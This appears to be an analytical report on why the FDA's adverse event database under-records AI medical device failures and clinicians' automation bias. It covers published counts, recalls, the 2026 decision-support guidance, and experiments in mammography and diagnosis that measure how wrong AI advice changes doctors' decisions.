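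The 8% does not measure the AI's share. A report that a heart monitor missed a pause might not mention software, but a specialist might still judge the event AI-related. A frozen screen is a software problem that may have nothing to do with AI. Reuters' totals do not separate use problems either, although its reporters learned more about users by following up individual cases.

### Two products and most of the reports

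The largest academic count is in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), by Boris Babic and colleagues. Its final dataset has 943 reports linked to 823 devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, although the abstract gives the number of devices as about 950.

Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). A bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes had 319, mostly of misidentifications, and DarioHealth's glucose monitor had 275. That leaves 349 reports for the other 821 devices, so at most 351 of the 823 devices had any reports.

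Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table contradicts the 98% figure. The four largest product codes, the FDA's labels for types of device, cover 776 reports, or 82%, and no four devices can account for more than that. The reports are concentrated, but the evidence that they are more concentrated for AI devices than for other devices is weak.

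The concentration of reports in a few devices also makes studies hard to compare. Lyell and colleagues left out glucose meters, and 184 of their 266 events came from one mammography machine. The 2025 data can include at most 101 reports on that machine, because only the microbe instrument and the glucose monitor have more. Anyone comparing the two studies to see how AI failures had changed would mainly be comparing the mammography machine with the microbe instrument and the glucose monitor.

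None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. The study says 73% do not show whether the reporter was a health professional, but its counts come to 65%. For devices in general, the share is 43%. Some of these gaps would be hard to fill. In one case, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

Where companies did fill in the fields, Babic and colleagues found labels that did not match the narratives. Both reports marked "death" concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither family linked the death to the device. In another case, from January 2019, a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the result had been a false negative, and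 doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst's mistake, not its software.

The researchers consider "injury" the wrong label for that event because the device did not cause the harm. That seems too strict. Part 803 also covers injuries that involve user error, so the company may have been following the rule. The case also resembles the ones that matter for automation bias, since somebody presumably decided after the negative result that the patient could wait. But the account covers how the result came to be wrong and does not include how the doctors used it.

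Babic and colleagues write that many reports coded as algorithmic malfunctions actually described mistakes by technicians or analysts. They based this on reading the narratives and did not code or count the mistakes, so nobody can compare their impression with the 7% of events that Lyell and colleagues classed as use problems. They also did not look for clinicians who had accepted a wrong result.

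### Failures that appear only across many patients

Their deeper objection is that some failures of machine learning do not show up in any single event. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. If the scores were right, about 80 would have it, but only 30 do. The program is badly miscalibrated, but no individual score is clearly wrong, because an 80% chance of disease still leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. A doctor who learns that her patient is healthy has no obvious malfunction to report.

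Babic and colleagues name three other problems that they say the reporting system cannot capture.

| Problem | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changes | A hospital uses an admission tool, tested on general patients, to manage the queue for intensive care |
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients changes, even if that relationship stays the same | A glucose monitor trained on obese younger men serves older men who are not obese |
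| Algorithmic instability | Patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get very different results | A skin cancer program reacts to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and flags harmless moles in paler patients |

A problem with the mix of patients can reach MAUDE if it harms someone and the manufacturer investigates, so they overstate this a little. In an example from the IMDRF's coding guide, the manufacturer traced a missed pneumonia to unrepresentative training data. But it had to look beyond the one patient to find the cause, and it had reason to look only because somebody noticed the miss.

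People can also misread the output of a program that works perfectly. Babic and colleagues describe a diabetes tool that displays the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a patient is at high risk, instead of a probability. A log odds of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 62%, but a busy doctor could easily read it as 50%. That would be a misunderstanding of the output rather than excessive trust in it, but the reporting system would miss both because nothing malfunctioned.

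They propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. Manufacturers would also check for instability by comparing similar patients, and test performance in different demographic groups. Independent investigators would examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone filed a report. The researchers also favour labels, modelled on food labels, that describe the patients on whom a manufacturer trained and tested its product.

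Most of this would help establish whether an output was wrong. It would be much less useful for showing whether a clinician followed the output, because a quarterly update on a model's performance need not include clinicians' decisions. The independent investigations are the most likely exception, provided the investigators ask what the clinician thought before seeing the output.

### Why the totals differ

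*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by John Lin and colleagues, found about half as many reports as Babic's team did. It covered 691 devices, and only 36 of them accounted for all 489 events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Ren, Zheng and colleagues, counted devices rather than events and found reports for 52 of 903.

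| Study | Devices it searched for | How it matched reports | Period of reports | Result | Did it code use problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 508 from published catalogues, kept only with evidence of machine learning | Manufacturer and product name | January 2015 to October 2021 | 266 events | Yes, if they were the main problem |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 on the FDA's list, cleared by July 2023 | Clearance number | Up to November 2024 | 489 events | No |
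| Babic and colleagues | 823 cleared from 2010 to 2023 | FDA clearance files | 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports | No |
| Reuters | 1,357 on the FDA's list | Products on that list | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 reports | Not in its totals |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 on the FDA's list by August 2024 | Manufacturer and device name | Up to August 2024 | 52 devices with reports | Yes, for each device |

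Part of the gap between 489 and 943 probably comes from how reports were matched to devices. A search by clearance number misses reports that omit the number. A search by name finds those reports but may also include older versions of a product that had no AI. The choice of devices also matters. The microbe instrument and the glucose monitor together have 594 reports in the 2025 data, so a total of 489 cannot include all of them, even though Lin's team searched almost a year later.

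Reuters' total is the highest, although it covers less than five years. Reuters used the longest list and the most recent reports, so its higher total is not evidence that AI devices have become more dangerous.

Lin and colleagues coded user errors only in the documents behind the FDA's decisions to let devices onto the market. Those documents mentioned a risk to health for only 42 of the 691 devices. They mentioned user errors, such as misreading results, for 30 devices and algorithm errors for 29. The study sorted events that happened after the devices went on sale only into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, so it can't show whether users misunderstood results in the ways some manufacturers had told the FDA they might.

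The products most likely to lead to automation bias may hardly appear in any of these totals. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an undated count by a consultancy, found no reports for 244 stand-alone AI products. These include software that puts urgent scans first, marks suspicious lesions or looks for fractures, and radiologists work directly with the output of most of them. The count of zero is probably not exact, because Babic's table has two reports under the code for triage software, but two is very few for a type of product with 83 authorised devices.

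### Use problems counted by device

Ren and colleagues' analysis is the only one since 2023 that systematically codes use problems. They sorted the standard problem codes in MAUDE reports into 27 broad groups and recorded, for each device, whether a problem in each group had ever been reported. They did the same with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of the 903 devices, 77 had at least one report or notice.

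| Type of problem | Devices | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 38 | 49% |
| Use of the device | 31 | 40% |
| Output | 26 | 34% |
| Human-device interface | 7 | 9% |

The 40% is a share of devices, so it is compatible with the 7% in the 2023 study, which is a share of events. If a machine has 184 reports of broken parts and one of a wrong setting, use problems make up 1 in 185 events, but a count by device records the machine once under each kind of problem. We can therefore conclude from the 40% that use problems occur with many kinds of AI device, but not how often they occur with any of them. The use category also includes failing to clean or maintain a device properly.

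The study could not have identified automation bias, because it relied on the official codes and none of them is specific to automation bias. The researchers also reduced each device to a set of yes-or-no answers, after which they could no longer see which reports had led to a "yes".

Another 2026 study used clinic records instead of device reports to trace wrong recommendations through to clinicians' decisions. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,469 patient encounters at 16 clinics in Kenya where staff used a language model. Reviewers judged the model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. MAUDE reports usually omit this link between output and decision. The 67 cases may not all reflect automation bias, since some clinicians might have chosen the same treatment without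 the model.

### What a recall can establish

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than a report, in which anyone can allege that software gave a wrong result. In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that the FDA considers in violation of its laws. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company has to give its reasons and investigate the cause. The manufacturer provides most of the analysis, but the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense and considers an inspection for the more serious recalls.

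One study covers 162 recalls of AI devices. Companies attributed 68 (42%) to software design and 13 (8%) to the design of the device. The cause of another 37 (23%) was still under investigation, so a recall doesn't always show what went wrong. "Software design" is also a broad category that doesn't separate a machine-learning model from the rest of the program.

Recalls are more informative than single adverse event reports about whether devices give wrong results. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recall events among 950 devices, counting a recall once for each device it affected. Of these, 109 (60%) were for diagnostic or measurement errors. One recall in Lin and colleagues' data was for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment. A single report of a missed diagnosis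 can't establish low sensitivity, because the miss might be one of the errors that the label allows for. The recall shows that the company accepted there was a problem with the product.

Connecting a recall to a particular patient is still hard, because the hospital may have been running a version of the software that did not have the defect. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. A report that leaves out the version may therefore be impossible to match to a recall.

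Recalls provide much less information about users. Lee and colleagues had no category for use errors, and Chen and colleagues found that companies attributed only two of 162 recalls to such errors. That count seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who write that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls".

Their data do not fully support that phrase. Of the 43 devices in their study that companies recalled, 12 had a reported use problem, more than had any other type of problem. But the researchers did not check whether the use problem led to the recall, or even came before it. A widely used device is likely to get more reports of every kind, and a recall may prompt people to report problems. In their statistical model, devices with a reported use problem were recalled at 3.3 times the rate of otherwise similar devices, but the 95% credible interval was wide, from 0.97 to 10.71,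 and included no difference.

The figure of two recalls may also be too low because a recall can list a design defect as the cause and leave out the use error it encouraged. For example, if users keep choosing the wrong item from a confusing menu, the company will probably fix the menu and give the cause as software design. And if a radiologist defers to software that is performing as labeled, the company has no defect to correct and there will be no recall.

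## Which cases of reliance never reach the database?

Most cases of reliance probably never reach MAUDE. Someone first has to discover that the output was wrong, link the patient's harm to the software and tell the manufacturer, which then has to decide that it must report the case. A jammed scanner arm is much easier to identify as the problem. The reporting rules also don't cover some clinical software, because the law does not treat it as a device.

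### Nobody notices the error

The hypothetical radiologist described earlier dismisses a faint density on a mammogram because the software has not marked it. The density is an early cancer, but nothing looks wrong that day, since the software seems to have run normally and she agreed with it.

If the cancer grows, another doctor may find it a year or two later. Someone then has to go back to the first image, see that the density was already there, and check what the software displayed at the time. The radiologist has to remember why she dismissed the density, perhaps after reading thousands of other images. If the patient has moved to another hospital, the radiologist may never hear about the cancer.

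A false alarm can be even harder to recognise. If a radiologist recalls a healthy patient because of a wrong mark, the follow-up test will be normal, but many recalls made for good reasons also lead to normal results. The patient has had an unnecessary test and some anxious days, and nobody has much reason to look for a mistake.

Most events in the 2023 study of ML devices were different because the machine captured no data, which staff could hardly miss.

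### The hospital sees a missed diagnosis

Even if the hospital reviews the mammogram, it can reasonably record a missed cancer, discuss it with the radiologist and stop there. It has to report a serious injury if a device may have contributed to it, but it will only do so if somebody considers the software a possible cause. The density is visible on the image, so the radiologist's mistake may seem to need no further explanation.

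Health professionals often fail to report even the device events they recognise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of different groups of professionals. About 45% of respondents across 16 surveys had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% across 17 surveys had ever reported one. The results varied far more between surveys than chance would explain, so neither average is a good guide to a particular hospital. The surveys also cover only events that respondents knew about, so they miss cases where a doctor followed a wrong result and never found out.

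Lack of training may explain some of the missing reports. Holtzman and Redberg (2025) write that medical trainees do not routinely learn how to report a safety event involving a device.

Reports about stand-alone software are rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of the 5.1 million events reported from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000, carried product codes for such software. That count leaves out software built into larger machines, and it could be low because the products are safe or because failures go unreported.

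Some stroke software analyses brain scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. The FDA wrote to healthcare providers about evidence that they "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices", and warned that using the programs for other purposes could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The 2023 study searched MAUDE for known programs of this kind but found no related events. Its search ended in October 2021, and clinicians can misuse a program without harming anyone, so there may have been no harmful events to find. Even so, someone who read only those reports would not have learned of a problem that the FDA considered serious enough to write to providers about.

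### The label allowed for the error

If the hospital does tell the manufacturer about the mammogram, the company may find that the device's label allows for such misses and argue that there was no malfunction.

The label may also make the radiologist responsible for the decision. In earlier work, the 2023 study's team found that most ML devices offering clinicians a diagnosis or treatment recommendation require the user to confirm it. One label states that the clinician "retains the ultimate responsibility for making the pertinent diagnosis". Another warns users not to rely solely on the device to make or confirm a diagnosis.

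A company could use such wording to argue that its software did not contribute to the missed cancer. That argument would be weak if the patient suffered serious harm, because the company must report the case even if the device was only a possible factor. But if another doctor caught the cancer in time, the company would probably have nothing to report, even though the radiologist had relied on the software just as much.

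### The manufacturer blames the user

Several manufacturers in the 2023 study attributed an event to the user without further explanation. One concluded that its device had not caused or contributed to the event and that "the incident was a result of user error". Another suggested that inaccurate scans "may be attributed to training or improper scanning of the patient". A third wrote: "The system and software functioned as designed. This was a use error related event."

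The exception was the maker of radiotherapy planning software, which wrote in two reports that "usability improvements will be considered to prevent similar use errors in the future". The company committed only to considering improvements, but it acknowledged that a better design might have prevented the mistake, an acknowledgement missing from the other statements. Other companies may have improved their products without mentioning it in a report.

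There are good reasons to take a manufacturer's explanation seriously. The company can test its software, examine any logs and compare what the user did with the instructions. Outsiders can also check some of its claims. For example, a consumer ECG device that looks only for irregular rhythms can't rule out a heart attack, even if its maker benefits from saying so. Blaming the user also doesn't excuse a company from reporting a death or serious injury, so it has no need to invent a user error to avoid reporting.

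But software can function as designed and still be badly designed. The claim that a device did not contribute because the user made an error is also hard to reconcile with the reporting rules, which treat user error as one way a device can contribute. And "may be attributed" is a guess, perhaps by someone who never examined the device. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, only 37% of the events reported from 2015 to 2019 had a record that the manufacturer had evaluated the device. Sometimes a company cannot evaluate it, for example because the hospital has thrown it away, but then the company's conclusion about the user deserves less confidence.

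These statements are better evidence when they describe what the person did. The account of the radiotherapy planner who clicked on the wrong function is decent evidence of a use error, while "training or improper scanning" is closer to a suspicion.

Even a well-supported finding of user error may not show whether the clinician relied on the device. A mammography software company could correctly write that its software functioned as designed and that the user made an error, without showing whether the radiologist deferred to the software. If nobody was harmed, the company could keep even that information in its complaint files instead of sending it to the FDA.

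### Software that the law does not count as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, so its makers have no duty to send the FDA device reports about it. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains how it interprets the four criteria that a software function has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
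2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, and its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

Software that analyses mammograms or heart rhythms fails the first criterion, so it is still a device. Software that advises patients rather than professionals is also a device. But many common functions of hospital systems can fall outside the definition of a device, including warnings about drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions, standard order sets and screening reminders.

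Some of these functions can lead to omission errors. In two of the older health IT incidents, clinicians ordered duplicate or additional medication through a system that gave no warning. If the same thing happened today with a warning function that met all four criteria, its maker would not have to report the incident, even if the patient died.

The fourth criterion depends on how the maker intends clinicians to use the software. A company can explain the basis for every recommendation and intend doctors to check it, but a busy doctor may accept the recommendations without checking them. FDA says developers may in some cases need usability tests to show whether they meet the criterion. Without such tests, the exclusion rests on the expectation that clinicians will use their own judgement, and it removes the duty to report cases in which they didn't.

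### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a small correction. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score failed the third criterion under the 2022 version and was therefore a device.

The FDA still considers software to fail this criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency no longer intends to enforce device law requirements. The FDA gives pairs of examples to show the limits of this policy.

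| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |
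| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note from the law firm Cooley, describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device" software. Strictly, it is still a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency could reverse that choice. The distinction makes little difference to MAUDE, because the policy refers to device requirements in general and, as worded, would cover reporting as well as review before sale.

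This could hide a lot of reliance. A clinician given a list of options has to choose between them, but one given a single recommendation can simply agree.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It defines the bias to include both commission and omission errors. The agency expects the bias to be stronger in urgent decisions because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth criterion.

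The only source cited for this rule about clinicians is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. Cooley objects that the paper predates widespread smartphone use and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The paper's age doesn't make it wrong, but one paper from another field is weak evidence for the rule.

### Did the guidance deregulate much?

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior review. Gonzalez and Newberger also see a push towards deregulation and ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The law firm Covington, however, sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation, and Cooley calls the changes incremental.

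The FDA's discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions now appears under the fourth criterion, and software must meet all four criteria to escape the definition of a device. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, is therefore wrong to say that the FDA removed this discussion and so widened the exclusion.

Moving the discussion may even have preserved its effect. The FDA now excuses some software that fails the third criterion, but only if it meets the others. A program that gives a single, urgent recommendation still fails the fourth, so the new policy doesn't cover it. Alarms for sepsis or stroke also remain devices.

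The 6 January version retained some wording about time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted a reference of this kind in its 29 January correction.

The guidance therefore changed little for urgent decisions, as Covington and Cooley suggest, but it considerably loosened the rules for single recommendations and risk scores. Covington notes that the FDA does not define when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate, so developers will usually have to judge this first, and how much the rules loosen in practice will depend on them.

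It is also unclear how the criteria apply to chatbots for clinicians. Covington says the guidance doesn't address AI, which is nearly right. The FDA mentions AI and machine learning among the methods that a developer might describe to users, but that doesn't determine which chatbots are devices.

### Reports that arrive late or merged

Some events reach MAUDE too late to be useful. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between a manufacturer learning of an event and the FDA receiving its report. Over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, according to BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

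That figure includes reports with missing or invalid dates. Only 600,497 reports, about 13.5% of the total, were known to be late. They included 1,004 deaths (7% of all reported deaths) and 401,442 malfunctions (14% of all reported malfunctions). Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the delays may barely affect research on many other products.

Late reports still reach the database, although a researcher who has stopped collecting data will miss them. Lateness affects reports of broken parts and reports of reliance in roughly the same way. But the researchers measured delay from when the manufacturer heard about the event. In the mammogram case, most of the delay would probably come before that, while the cancer grew, so the report could describe a decision made two years earlier and still count as on time.

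For years, the FDA let some manufacturers summarise events instead of reporting each one publicly. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, a hidden database held reports of serious injuries and malfunctions for about 100 devices, although companies still had to report deaths in MAUDE. An FDA official said the programme was for issues the agency already knew well.

The FDA ended that programme in 2019 but kept a voluntary one for quarterly summaries. Medical Device Network describes the voluntary programme as covering only malfunctions, with the data public in MAUDE. The agency argued that this would free up resources to focus on deaths and serious injuries.

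The November 2026 study in *The BMJ* found that companies had increasingly relied on summaries to report harm, and that more than half of those summaries identified no device or use problem. Kenner writes that the FDA allowed summary reporting through exemptions it never made public.

The nearly 12,000 events that the summaries left uncounted are few compared with the millions of reports in the database, though they could matter a great deal for a single product. The missing detail is a bigger problem for studying reliance. A summary of 40 missed cancers might be enough to identify a problem with a program, but it could not show which of the 40 radiologists had noticed the tumour before seeing the program's output.

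Individual reports can be just as vague. Many identify neither a device problem nor a use problem, and openFDA also counted 16,051 uses of the term "Insufficient Device Problem Information" from 13 May to 10 September 2026. According to MedTech Dive, those filing reports often miscategorise deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so a researcher who reads only the reports marked "death" will miss some deaths.

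### Which gaps hide reliance more?

Late reports, merged reports and clinicians' general failure to report hide both defects and reliance. Reliance is reported less often than defects mostly because someone must notice that the output was wrong, connect it with the harm and explain the clinician's decision.

In the hypothetical example below, a frozen screen harms 1,000 patients, and another 1,000 are harmed because clinicians deferred to a wrong result. The percentages are invented.

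| What has to happen | Frozen screen: share, and cases left | Deference: share, and cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds out that the software failed or gave a wrong result | 100%, 1,000 | 50%, 500 |
| The hospital connects the harm with the software | 100%, 1,000 | 20%, 100 |
| The hospital tells the manufacturer | 50%, 500 | 50%, 50 |
| The manufacturer sends a report | 80%, 400 | 80%, 40 |
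| The report describes what happened well enough to recognise it | 100%, 400 | 10%, 4 |

Frozen screens and clinician deference caused harm equally often, but a researcher would find 100 cases of frozen screens for every recognisable case of deference. Hospitals and manufacturers failed to pass on the same share of both, which reduced the totals but didn't change the ratio.

The example may overstate how often reliance is reported, because it assumes that manufacturers report both kinds of case equally often. Manufacturers might report fewer cases of deference if the wrong results were within the accuracy stated on the label. That gap hides reliance in particular, since the software has no defect. Blaming the user can hide either a poor design or a clinician's trust in the result. The Cures Act exclusion also hides both, but it covers software that clinicians are supposed to check for themselves,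 so a failure to check is one of the main things that can go wrong.

A silent software fault is harder to detect than a frozen screen, but easier to detect than a clinician's deference to the software. If a faulty update stops a program from marking some cancers, a single radiologist is unlikely to notice. But the company may find the fault through its own tests or a complaint from another hospital, and can then look for other affected patients. Testing the software would not reveal that a radiologist saw a density and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Unless she recorded her reasoning at the time, someone would have to ask her why she dismissed it.

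## What evidence would separate automation bias from a software defect?

A manufacturer can often check for a software defect after the event by running the same version on the same image. Having the radiologist reread the image without the program's output can't show whether automation bias affected her original decision, because she has by then learned that the patient has cancer.

Researchers get around this by comparing groups of decisions. The size of the bias is the extra error that wrong advice causes:

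automation bias = P(error given wrong advice) − P(error given no advice)

Suppose 100 radiologists read a mammogram with the software's result on the screen. The software has missed a tumour, and 60 of the radiologists miss it too. Another 100 read the same mammogram without the software, and 45 miss the tumour. Automation bias therefore raises the miss rate by 15 percentage points. A device report describes one of the 60, and it usually can't show whether that radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway.

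### A famous result without an unaided comparison

According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from a mammography study published in 2023. In that study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

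| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Neither the paper's abstract nor the review mentions any readings without suggestions, so these figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones. The gap of about 60 points for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit of right ones. For example, if those radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20.

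Images with wrong AI suggestions may also be harder to diagnose, as they were in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. This study of ear infections used an invented AI that was right on 18 images and wrong on three. Participants did worse on those three even before they saw any AI output.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This trial also lacked an unaided group.

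Because the trial was randomised, the errors probably caused the 14-point difference. But the other group had correct advice rather than none, so we can't use the trial to estimate the second term of the formula. The 14-point figure is also an average that includes cases where the advice was correct and physicians who never looked at it. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

### Experiments that measured unaided decisions

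In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians on real cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They worked on three cases without AI and then on six in which a model scored the likelihood of each condition. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to a version that showed every score or one that withheld scores likely to mislead.

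On the conditions the researchers had identified as likely to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with the scores. This puts the bias at 12 percentage points. Unnecessary treatment and missed treatment both became more common. About one in nine of these scores was correct, because the researchers wanted to imitate an imperfect filter, so entirely wrong scores might have caused slightly more errors. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

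The version that withheld scores displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that this message was not an opinion about the patient. Even so, they failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. So a program can apparently influence a decision even by giving no answer. The radiologist in the missed-tumour example also received no answer.

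In the second experiment, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in consultations chosen at random. The other consultations served as the comparison, and the researchers knew what the assistant had suggested in those too.

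When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the figures were 55.8% and 38.8%, a difference of 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent.

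The 40% is the more useful figure for reading device reports. In those 19 consultations, the doctor gave the same wrong answer as the software without having seen the software's answer. A misleading case can lead both to the same error. The software's only input was also the conversation, so a doctor who pursued a wrong idea could have led the software to it. If the doctors had been shown the software's suggestions, all 19 matches would have looked like reliance.

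The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missed-tumour example. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product.

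On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, their false alarm rate fell from 79% without AI to 61% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three false marks. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and two did with it.

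Readers flagged less in the second round in both groups of images. Because every reader worked without AI first, some of the lost sensitivity could reflect a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round. Eye-tracking gives some support to automation bias as the explanation. Readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

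| Study | Error | Without advice | With wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Wrong treatment decision | 38% | 50% | +12 points |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Same wrong diagnosis as the software | 38.8% | 55.8% | +17 points |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | 29% | 61% | +32 points |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 79% | 61% | −18 points |

These figures also allow a rough estimate for a single case. Suppose a report says only that the software marked nothing and the radiologist missed the cancer. If the radiologist and the image resemble those in the mammography study, about 29 of every 61 such misses would have happened anyway, so the chance that the software changed the outcome is 32 in 61, or about 52%. The same calculation gives about 30% for the Madrid doctors and 24% for the respiratory cases. The true shares could be higher, because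 wrong advice may have prompted some people to look again and get the answer right. Even so, these estimates are too uncertain to classify a single report with confidence.

Comparing readings made with and without AI can also change what a study seems to show about reader experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times, so they were suspicious of more than a third of these scans even without AI. Each group provided only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect.

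### Influence without agreement

Poor advice doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult sepsis cases. In 47.1% of unaided decisions, physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel had rated best. The figure was 56.3% for physicians who saw a single AI recommendation, although always following it would have achieved only 31.8%. The improvement over unaided decisions was not statistically significant, and the figures mix good and poor advice, so they don't give a value for the formula.

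The AI influenced these physicians. They chose its exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly different when the advice was poor. Others adopted only part of its plan, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but changing the drugs. When the advice was poor, plans close to the AI's were much more often optimal than plans further away. An investigator who recorded only whether a doctor "followed" the software would miss this partial influence.

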